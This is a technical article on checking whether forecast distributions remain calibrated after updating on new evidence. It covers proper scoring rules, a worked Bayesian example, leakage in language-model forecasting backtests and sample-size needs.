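# Checking that a predictive distribution stays calibrated after it is updated on new evidence

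## What an updated forecast is and when it counts as calibrated

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution that a forecaster states for a quantity before anyone knows its value. Weather services and central banks publish them, and language models now produce them too. An update replaces one predictive distribution with another for the same quantity after new evidence arrives. Statisticians have long had methods for checking stated probabilities against outcomes. Updates make this checking harder, because a forecaster's probabilities can match the outcomes well even if the forecaster used the evidence poorly.

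Suppose a model forecasts next month's inflation as a normal distribution with a mean of 2.8% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. It is then given a report whose early price data point to 3.2%, and it updates the mean to 3.0% and the standard deviation to 0.14 points. The direction of both changes seems sensible, but it is not obvious that their sizes are right. Next month's inflation figure will be only weak evidence, because it is a single outcome. If inflation comes in at 3.3%, the new distribution gave a miss at least that large a probability of about 3%, so either the model was wrong or it was unlucky.

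Real forecasts often move in this way. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) tracked the distributions for upcoming US economic releases implied by traders' prices on Kalshi, a federally regulated prediction market. The average forecast for consumer price inflation in May 2025 drifted down after the April figure came in lower than expected. *LEAP* (2026) describes a similar process for language models, in which an AI agent gathers evidence dated no later than a fixed cutoff and then forecasts quantities such as a closing price or a published economic indicator.

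The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) separates the information a forecaster has at a given moment from the query, which specifies the target, the time horizon and the rule for resolving the question. A change to a forecast counts as an update only if the information changes and the query stays the same. If a model switches from forecasting headline inflation to forecasting core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) while processing an inflation report, its two distributions describe different quantities, and the difference between them doesn't show how it used the evidence.

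### Four ways to report the same distribution

The model's first distribution, with mean 2.8% and standard deviation 0.2, can reach an evaluator in several forms.

- A density gives the relative likelihood of each value. It peaks at 2.8%, where its height is about 2 per percentage point. That height is not a probability; areas under the curve are.
- A cumulative distribution function, usually written F, gives the probability that the outcome is at or below each value. Here F(3.0%) is about 0.84.
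- A quantile runs the other way, from a probability to a value. The 10th percentile is about 2.54% and the 90th about 3.06%, so the model gives inflation an 80% chance of landing between them.
- A sample is a set of random draws: 2.71%, 2.96%, 2.83% and so on. The share of draws at or below a value estimates F at that value.

Kalshi's prices are close to the cumulative form. Each contract pays one dollar if the outcome exceeds a threshold, so its price estimates 1 − F at that threshold. In July 2025, a contract that would pay if the federal funds rate (the US central bank's policy rate) was above 4.0% in December last traded at 40 cents, and the contract for 4.25% last traded at 22 cents. Diercks and colleagues took the difference as an 18% probability that the rate would fall between the two. They warn that such prices may include a risk premium and that prices of thinly traded contracts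 in the tails can go stale. Miscalibration may therefore come from converting prices into probabilities rather than from the traders' beliefs.

In practice, the four forms carry different amounts of information. A complete density, cumulative function or set of quantiles determines the other two, but a model's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles alone don't show how far out the remaining 20% of its probability lies. Samples are rougher still in the tails. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), for example, treats each run of a forecasting method as one draw from its predictive distribution and uses ten runs, too few to show much about an event with a 1% chance. Samples also have an advantage, explained in *Model output*, the documentation for hubs where modelling teams submit forecasts in a shared format. Draws from a joint distribution can record that a high figure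 in May tends to go with a high figure in June, whereas quantiles and cumulative probabilities describe one quantity at a time.

### Calibration, sharpness and proper scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which outcomes occur. If a model states many 80% intervals, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them. Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. Sharpness can therefore be measured on the day of the forecast, but calibration can be checked only after the outcomes are known.

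The distinction matters for updates because news tends to sharpen forecasts whether or not the extra confidence is justified. In Kalshi's data for 2022 to 2025, the variance of the distribution for the federal funds rate fell substantially after economic announcements, especially inflation releases, and it fell most when the release matched expectations. A well-informed market would behave this way, but an overconfident one might too. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes the usual aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, on the basis of the available information.

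A scoring rule folds both qualities into one number. It is a function S(P, y) that gives a penalty to the predictive distribution P once the outcome y is known, so lower is better. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty of stating P when outcomes really follow Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. This is the form that Waghmare and Ziegel use in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025); Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, which turns the inequality round.

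Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property, such as one that penalizes the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely then expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the distance is squared, the expected penalties become 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

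Propriety also holds for forecasts that depend on evidence. Here the model is a rule that turns each possible report x into a distribution for the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem showing that, under a strictly proper score, the average penalty over all reports and outcomes is lowest only if the stated distribution equals the true conditional distribution of the outcome given x, for every x outside a set with probability zero. A model that overreacts to good news and underreacts to bad news therefore cannot reach the minimum, even if its errors cancel.

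### Calibrated relative to which information?

The true conditional distribution of an outcome depends on the information one conditions on. An information set is everything a forecast may draw on, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes as "data, expertise, theories and assumptions at hand". A forecast F is ideal relative to an information set A if it equals the conditional distribution of the outcome Y given A, so that F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | A) for every value y.

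A forecast can be ideal relative to its information set even if that set contains very little. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July from a smoothed record of past 4 July temperatures. A forecaster who issues that distribution every year, without using current weather data, will be calibrated as long as the climate stays stable. A meteorologist with that morning's observations can issue a much narrower distribution and also be calibrated.

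Gneiting and Ranjan give a numerical example in which μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome, given μ, is normal with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who sees μ should state that second distribution, while one who does not should state a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, because the variance of μ adds to the variance that remains once μ is known.

More information helps on average, if the forecaster uses it correctly. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, compared two ideal forecasts, one based on all the information behind the other plus some more. Under a strictly proper score, the better-informed forecast has a lower expected penalty, unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged, in which case the penalties are equal. This result applies only to ideal forecasts, so a forecaster who misreads a report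 may well score worse after reading it than before. It also holds only on average, so a correct update can still move a forecast away from the truth, as when inflation is heading for 2.8% but noise pushes the report's reading up to 3.2%.

Evaluators often do not know what information a forecaster had, so they need a standard they can apply without knowing it. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, called this standard auto-calibration. A forecaster meets it if, among all the cases in which they state the same predictive distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. Every ideal forecast is auto-calibrated, but not every auto-calibrated forecast is ideal. Suppose the inflation report has informative chapters on energy and wages, and a model makes perfect use of the energy chapter but ignores the wage chapter. Its distributions are ideal relative to the energy data, and therefore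 auto-calibrated, but they are not ideal relative to the whole report. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes that the available information is usually richer than what the forecast contains, and that the forecaster may have overlooked something relevant.

Whether a reader can take a forecast at face value depends on what else they know. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), someone who learns an auto-calibrated forecast and has no other relevant information should use it as it stands. A reader who has also seen the wage chapter should adjust it.

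Researchers disagree about how far a test of calibration should consider the information behind a forecast. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, follow the statistician Philip Dawid's principle of judging forecasts only from the pairs of forecast and outcome, regardless of how the forecasts were made. Tsyplakov argues that calibration is about conditioning, and that the information behind a forecast belongs in the definition. Dawid's principle is practical because, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes, an evaluator can condition on the forecast itself without access to the forecaster's full information. With an updated forecast, though, the evaluator usually supplied the new report, or at least has a copy, and needs to test whether the model used it properly. The relevant standard for an update is the ideal forecast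 given the earlier information and the new evidence together.

Auto-calibration is hard to check even by itself. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes it as the strongest notion of calibration that uses only forecasts and outcomes, and as difficult to verify in practice except for yes-or-no outcomes. A forecast of a yes-or-no outcome is one number, so an evaluator can gather all the cases where the model gave 70%, but a forecast of inflation is a whole curve, which the model may never repeat.

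A forecast reported as samples can fail auto-calibration even when the distribution behind it is correct. Resin and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster knows the correct distribution exactly and reports it as a handful of random draws. Averaged over many cases, the reports match the outcomes. But each report, taken literally, puts all its probability on the few values drawn, and a continuous outcome will almost never equal any of them. If an evaluator treats ten runs of a language model as its predictive distribution, a calibration failure may therefore come from reporting the forecast as samples rather than from the model.

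### Four forecasters and one piece of evidence

In a small artificial case, we can say exactly what a correct update is. N(m, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The outcome Y follows N(0, 1). The evidence is X = Y + noise, where the noise also follows N(0, 1) and is independent of Y. In terms of inflation, zero stands for 2.8% and one unit for 0.2 percentage points, so a report that points to 3.2% is x = 2.

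Bayes' rule says that the density of Y after seeing x is proportional to the density of Y before, times the density of the evidence given Y:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(−y²/2) × exp(−(x − y)²/2).

Adding the two exponents and completing the square gives

y²/2 + (x − y)²/2 = (y − x/2)² + x²/4.

The last term does not involve y, so it only rescales the density. The remaining factor, exp(−(y − x/2)²), has the shape of a normal density with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so the correct update is N(x/2, 1/2). The prior and the report are equally reliable here, so the mean moves halfway to the report, and the variance is half that of either source alone. For x = 2, the update has a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 0.14 points, which matches the model's forecast at the beginning.

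All four forecasters state N(0, 1) before the evidence arrives. That is the ideal forecast at that stage, so any fault in their later forecasts comes from the update.

| Forecaster | Distribution after seeing x | Mean and standard deviation when the report points to 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | N(x/2, 1/2) | 3.0%, 0.14 points |
| Evidence-ignoring | N(0, 1) | 2.8%, 0.20 points |
| Prior-ignoring | N(x, 1) | 3.2%, 0.20 points |
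| Overconfident | N(x/2, 1/4) | 3.0%, 0.10 points |

The evidence-ignoring forecaster repeats the old distribution whatever the report contains. The prior-ignoring forecaster takes the report's reading as the best guess and allows for the noise in it, but does not account for the fact that extreme readings come from noise more often than from extreme outcomes. The overconfident forecaster gets the centre right but states half the correct variance, as if both the prior and the report were twice as precise as they are.

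Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery simulated a similar set of forecasters, which they called caricatures. Their best-informed forecaster observes the centre of the true distribution directly. Here the forecaster sees only noisy evidence and has to weigh it against what was known before, and real updates tend to go wrong at that step.

In this example, Bayes' rule gives the correct update. For real inflation, nobody knows the true conditional distribution, and each report arrives only once and is followed by a single outcome, so an evaluator has to rely on indirect evidence. The correct update has the lowest expected score, but outside artificial examples nobody knows what that score is, so a model that beats its rivals may still score much worse than the correct update would. Calibration checks test for patterns that every ideal forecast must show, but some forecasts that aren't ideal show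 them too.

According to Tsyplakov, a forecast is ideal exactly when it meets the following condition. For any quantity that depends on the outcome and the available information, the difference between that quantity and its average under the forecast must be uncorrelated with every function of that information. There are infinitely many such functions, and a finite set of cases can test only a few. He also constructs a series in which each value depends on the previous one through a rule so complicated that the usual tests do not reject the forecast N(0, 1), although a forecaster who knew the rule could give a far narrower distribution. This leaves open whether scores and calibration checks can ever certify an updated distribution or can only fail to reject it.

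## Choosing the cases to test on

Testing whether a forecaster's updates are calibrated takes many cases. In the long run, the overconfident forecaster's updated 90% intervals contain about 76% of outcomes and the correct forecaster's contain 90%, so a single inflation figure inside an interval does little to tell the two forecasters apart. Choosing the cases badly can invalidate the test.

### What to record

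Each case needs the earlier distribution, the evidence, the updated distribution and the outcome, along with the time of each. Evidence and outcomes should be dated by when they became public. For example, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked on 1 July 2026 about UK economic growth in the second quarter. The quarter had already ended, but the question was still fair because the statistics office did not publish its first estimate until 13 August.

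*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds records of this kind from 1,568 resolved events on the prediction market Polymarket. A language model forecasts each event on a fixed set of dates, usually three to ten, and can search only news dated up to then. In one version the model starts afresh on each date. In another it is given a notebook with its previous assessment, which is closer to a test of updating because its earlier forecast is available to revise.

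The evaluator should score the same questions before and after the evidence, because otherwise a change in the average score may come from a change in the questions. Of the 230 events that Ye and colleagues used for evaluation, only 67 have a fourth forecast date and only 25 have a fifth, so an average for the fifth date covers a small and unusual group.

Missing answers can mislead in the same way. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 with the notebook. But the share of unusable replies also fell, from 4.49% to 0.53%, and they scored those replies as if the model had given every option equal probability. Where the model gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, its score was 0.001 worse with it.

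### Keeping the answer out of the evidence

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often run backtests, in which they pose a question as of some past date and score the forecast immediately. However, information from after that date can reach the forecaster, a problem called leakage. Leakage is especially harmful in a test of updates, because the outcome is revealed along with the evidence and the model seems to have used the evidence very well.

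In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. Some sites had updated old pages, and others displayed the wrong date. One article from 2016 had a sidebar about a December 2023 missile launch, which answered a question about North Korean launches.

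The researchers then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. Always answering 50% would earn a Brier score of 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks, so almost all of the improvement came from the leaks. The researchers had picked questions with at least one page that gave the answer away, so the average distortion across all questions would be smaller.

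Even a partial leak of the outcome can make a forecast look much more accurate than it is. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)², so a leak with w = 0.5 removes 75% of the squared error.

A leak can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a leak pulls the centre of the overconfident forecaster's update 29% of the way towards the true outcome. The forecaster's typical error falls from 0.71 units to 0.50, which equals its stated standard deviation. Its 90% intervals now contain 90% of outcomes, so the test doesn't detect the overconfidence.

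The safest evidence is an archive captured before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues combine one with live web pages, which a language model screens for later information without access to the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found later information in 14 that it had first let through.

It is important that the screener does not know the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that does see the answer, and acknowledges that it can block a genuine early article for hinting at the right result. The evidence then depends on the outcome, which the filter was meant to prevent. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds the simpler safeguard of blocking the websites that resolve the questions.

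Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several leaks that are harder to spot:

- **Search ranking.** A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Every page may be old, but today's search engine chose them.
- **Revised data.** After Enron changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, many databases stopped showing the original figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* likewise calls for data as they stood at the time, before later revisions.
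- **The choice of question.** Suppose a backtest in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows the question has resolved can rule out "yes". Paleka and colleagues advise using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

The model's own memory is another source of leaks. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model reading a 2021 US central bank statement. The model may appear to infer from the text that inflation is about to rise when it is actually recalling that inflation rose.

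To check whether a model was trained on the answers to test questions (leakage), researchers often compare its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers, but four still did better on the older questions. Training data contain more information relevant to the period near the cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have been trained on the answers.

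Using only questions posed after the cutoff is simpler. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months, because stated cutoffs are approximate. Using only questions posed after the model's release date is safer still.

### Grouping by what the forecaster knew

An evaluator may want to look at some cases separately, such as those with alarming reports. This is fair if the groups depend only on information the forecaster had. An ideal forecast remains calibrated within every such group, because it already takes that information into account. It does not remain calibrated if the evaluator groups cases by outcome.

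In the running example, inflation averages 3.0% across the months in which the report pointed to 3.2%. The correct forecaster predicts 3.0% for those months, and the prior-ignoring forecaster's 3.2% is too high. Suppose we instead select the months in which inflation turned out to be 3.2%. The reports in those months also average 3.2%, so the correct forecaster's updated predictions average 3.0% and look too low, while the prior-ignoring forecaster's average 3.2% and look perfect.

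A filter can select cases by their outcome without anyone noticing. Ye and colleagues removed events where the market already gave the correct answer a probability near 100%. Among events the market put at 98%, such a filter removes those that happened and keeps those that didn't, so even a calibrated market would look overconfident on the rest. Removing all events with near-certain forecasts, right or wrong, would avoid this.

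People often judge forecasters in this way after a disaster, by asking who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated this kind of judgement in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Each outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ varies from case to case with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The correct forecaster sees μ and states N(μ, 2/3). An uninformed forecaster always states N(0, 1), which is correct across all cases taken together. An alarmist sees μ but adds 2.5 to it every time.

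The table gives their average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome's step function, integrated over all values.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
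| Alarmist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The alarmist, who always forecasts too high, scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the highest 5%. Most outcomes that high landed well above μ, so the alarmist's forecasts come closest to them.

The same problem arises if the evaluator keeps every case but multiplies the score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the true density is g, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is no longer g but

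f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, this density puts all its probability above the threshold, so the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this with real forecasts. One model was trained on the ordinary CRPS and another on a version that gave more weight to cases with strong winds. On days with extreme winds, the second model's CRPS was 26% better. But it predicted such winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether they would occur was 18% worse.

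An evaluator who cares most about extremes can use the threshold-weighted CRPS instead:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The weight applies to the values z at which the score compares forecast and outcome, not to the outcome itself. Quiet months therefore still count, and the score penalizes the alarmist for every false alarm. If the forecast is a set of samples and only values above a threshold matter, the evaluator can raise every sample and outcome below the threshold up to it, then compute the ordinary CRPS.

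*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) recommends this score over one that evaluates only the predicted severity of an extreme event if one occurs. That alternative doesn't measure whether the predicted probability of the event was sensible.

However, the weighted score in the table barely separates the correct forecaster from the uninformed one. Lerch and colleagues found in several simulations that an unweighted score was better at identifying the superior forecast. Weights are useful when errors in the tail matter more, but they don't make up for a shortage of extreme cases.

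### Forecasts that depend on a premise

Some forecasts apply only if something else happens, such as a distribution for December inflation if the central bank cuts interest rates in June. An evaluator can score such a forecast only if the bank does cut. If the bank tends to cut when the economy looks weak, the scored cases come mostly from weak economies. Good results in those cases show little about what a cut would do in a strong economy.

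A worse problem arises when the forecast influences whether the premise comes true. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) study decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each option and a decision maker then picks one. Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The expert's reward depends on how much they improve the market's forecast.

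If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, nobody scores the correction to solar, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims that wind has no chance but still gives the honest 1/3 for solar, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point. The expert is not penalized for the dishonest forecast about wind because the company never tries wind.

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that scoring can stop an expert from gaining by steering the choice only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker picks an option at random and divides its score by d, the probability it had of being picked. Each option's expected contribution is then d × (score / d), which equals the score, so steering the choice does not help the expert. Choosing at random means the decision maker must sometimes choose an option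 that looks bad. The score of an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100, so a few rare cases can dominate the average.

A forecast may also change the outcome, as a public prediction about the stock market might. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that when this happens, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping test forecasts private until the outcome is known.

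### How many cases are enough

Suppose an evaluator measures the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's 90% intervals. With n independent cases, the standard error of that share is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), or 3 percentage points for 100 cases. A calibrated model could easily score from 84% to 96%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true share is 85% rather than 90%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

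n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 315 cases.

For monthly inflation, that is 26 years of data. Larger faults take fewer cases to detect, and about 43 would be enough to detect the forecaster's overconfidence in the running example.

These figures assume independent cases, but forecasts about the same event tend to be right or wrong together. If each event has m questions, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them in whether the interval contains the outcome, then n questions give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, 315 questions give about as much information as 105 independent ones.

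Running a model again adds no new outcomes. Ye and colleagues collected 3,188 forecasts from each model in each setting, but these came from four runs at 797 forecast points for only 230 events. They therefore resampled whole events rather than single forecasts to measure uncertainty in how forecasts changed over time.

Forecasts can also overlap in time. If a model makes a one-year inflation forecast every month, consecutive outcomes share eleven months of price changes. Lerch and colleagues describe a correction that adds the covariances between nearby scores when estimating the standard error.

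Different events can share a cause too. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about US politics and the economy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A model that assumed one winner could have scored very well or very badly on all of them. They recommend several separate test periods with different forecast dates, so that any one surprise affects only one period. Wang and colleagues' first set has 287 questions in nine subject areas, but all start from the same day, so a single shock that summer could have affected many of the answers.

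## Scoring the forecast before and after the update

For each case, an evaluator can score the forecasts from before and after the update against the same outcome. If the average penalty falls, the evidence improved the forecasts, but the revised distributions may still be wrong. The size of the fall depends on the scoring rule, and the choice of rule depends first on whether the model outputs a density, quantiles or samples.

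### Densities, quantiles and intervals

The log score suits forecasts that come as a density f:

log score = −ln f(y).

Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For a normal forecast with mean m and variance v, it equals

½ ln(2πv) + (y − m)²/(2v).

The first term falls as the forecast narrows, and the second grows as the outcome lands further from the mean, relative to the stated variance. Halving the variance lowers the first term by 0.35 nats and doubles the second.

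The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, not on how close the rest of the probability lay to it. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists wanted credit for near misses. The log score's penalty also has no upper limit. A model that gives zero density to the outcome gets an infinite penalty, and its average penalty stays infinite no matter how many good forecasts it makes.

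Rounded outcomes cause a different problem. If the statistics office publishes inflation to one decimal place, a model can put a spike 0.001 points wide on each of 2.8%, 2.9%, 3.0% and so on. Each spike is 100 times as high as the smooth density it replaces, which lowers the log score by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, without improving the forecast of inflation. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Evaluators can avoid it by scoring the probability of each published value instead of a density.

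For a single quantile, the usual penalty is the pinball loss. If a model states q as its quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

A stated 95th percentile of 3.2% incurs a loss of 0.095 if inflation is 3.3%, but only 0.005 if it is 3.1%. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they believe. Raising q by a small amount δ increases the loss by (1 − τ)δ if the outcome is below q and reduces it by τδ if the outcome is above. The expected increase and reduction balance when the outcome has probability τ of falling below q, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

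The interval score combines two quantiles. For a central interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

The score for a 90% interval is therefore its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Adding the pinball losses of the two endpoints and multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the same number.

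The interval score can separate forecasters whose intervals have the same coverage. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility depends on its latest value, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts. The first used the true conditional distribution, the second repeated the same interval every time, and the third minimised the average width while keeping the right coverage overall. All three contained about 95% of outcomes. Their average widths were 4.00, 5.45 and 3.79, in that order, and their interval scores, where lower is better, were 9.55, 16.09 and 10.64. The narrowest intervals scored worse than the true ones because they shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

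### The CRPS

The CRPS works for any forecast with a cumulative distribution F, including one made of samples. It has two equivalent forms:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. In the second form, the first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second term gives credit for spread, without which the best strategy would be to state a single value. The CRPS is in the same unit as the outcome, and for a forecast that is a single value it equals the absolute error.

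For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. With z = (y − m)/σ, and φ and Φ the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, it is

σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

The two rules can give conflicting results for a single month. Suppose the report indicates inflation of 3.2% and it turns out to be 3.3%, so x = 2 and y = 2.5 in the units of the running example.

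| Forecast for the month | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), before the report and for the evidence-ignoring forecaster after it | 4.04 | 1.94 |
| Correct | 2.82 | 1.11 |
| Prior-ignoring | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 4.73 | 1.22 |

The overconfident forecaster's log score was worse after the update than before it. Its CRPS improved, because the update moved the forecast closer to the outcome. Both rules ranked the forecaster that ignored the prior first, ahead of the correct one, because it was lucky that month.

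### From quantiles to the CRPS

A model that reports quantiles can also receive a CRPS, because the CRPS is twice the pinball loss added up over all levels:

CRPS = 2 ∫ (pinball loss at level τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The CRPS equals twice the quantile loss integrated over all levels τ. When the forecast's quantile q(τ) lies above the outcome y, the loss is (1 − τ)(q(τ) − y), which is the integral of (1 − τ) over the values z from y to q(τ). At a given z above y, the levels that contribute are those from F(z) to 1, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. Twice the integral of (1 − τ) over those levels is (1 − F(z))². The same argument gives F(z)² for a z below y. The CRPS integrates these squared gaps over z.

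In practice a model reports only a few quantiles, and evaluators average twice the pinball loss over the levels they have. The result depends on which levels they use. In the running example, the average over the nine deciles from 10% to 90% gives the correct forecaster 0.437, although the exact CRPS is 0.399. Levels near 0 and 1 have small losses, so leaving them out raises the average. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same levels.

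A score computed on a coarse grid of quantiles also doesn't measure the tails. Suppose two models state 2.54%, 2.80% and 3.06% as their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, but only one of them gives inflation a 1% chance of exceeding 6%. Their scores on these three quantiles will be identical whatever happens. This matters for updates because much of the penalty for overconfidence comes from the tails. Quantile levels below 10% and above 90% contribute only about 7% of the correct forecaster's CRPS, but about 40% of the difference between that score and the overconfident forecaster's higher one. An evaluator worried about overconfidence should ask for quantiles such as the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th.

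### Several quantities at once

A report may change a forecast for several quantities together, such as inflation in May and in June. The energy score extends the CRPS to this case:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where X, X′ and y are now lists of values and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The units matter. If one quantity is inflation in percentage points and another is employment in thousands of jobs, the jobs will dominate the distance unless the evaluator rescales them.

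The energy score responds to errors in each separate forecast and in how the quantities move together. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library, suggests the variogram score for evaluators who care mainly about how the quantities move together. This score compares the forecast's expected gap between each pair of quantities with the gap that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it isn't strictly proper. Raising the May and June forecasts by the same amount wouldn't change the score, so it can't replace a separate check of each month.

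### The four forecasters on average

Before the report, all four forecasters have an expected log score of 1.419 nats and an expected CRPS of 0.564. The table gives their expected scores afterwards, again in units of 0.2 percentage points.

| Forecaster | Log score | CRPS | Pinball loss at the 95% level | Score of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.072 | 0.399 | 0.073 | 2.92 |
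| Evidence-ignoring | 1.419 | 0.564 | 0.103 | 4.13 |
| Prior-ignoring | 1.419 | 0.564 | 0.103 | 4.13 |
| Overconfident | 1.226 | 0.409 | 0.084 | 3.36 |

The evidence-ignoring forecaster's scores don't change after the update. The prior-ignoring forecaster's average scores also stay the same, although its forecasts now move with every report. Its error is now the noise in the report, which has variance 1, the same as the variance of the outcome before the report. An evaluator who saw only the average scores before and after might conclude that this forecaster had ignored the evidence, when it had given it too much weight.

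The overconfident forecaster's score improves under every rule in the table, even though its intervals are too narrow. Moving the centre of the forecast to the right place improves the score more than halving the variance worsens it. A better score after an update therefore doesn't prove that the updated distribution is calibrated.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) tested neural networks that learn from example rows of a table and predict a distribution for one column of a new row. These models had the best log score and CRPS on the large majority of the 39 datasets. But with larger training sets, they were sometimes less well calibrated than neural networks trained for the particular task.

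The overconfident forecaster's CRPS is only 2.5% higher than the correct forecaster's, a difference an evaluator could easily dismiss as noise. The difference is small because the CRPS weights the pinball losses at all levels equally, and the losses near the centre are much larger than the differences in the tails. Both forecasters state the same median, so they have the same loss there, 0.282. The overconfident forecaster's loss is 15% higher at the 95% level and 40% higher at the 99% level, but the correct forecaster's losses at those levels are only 0.073 and 0.019.

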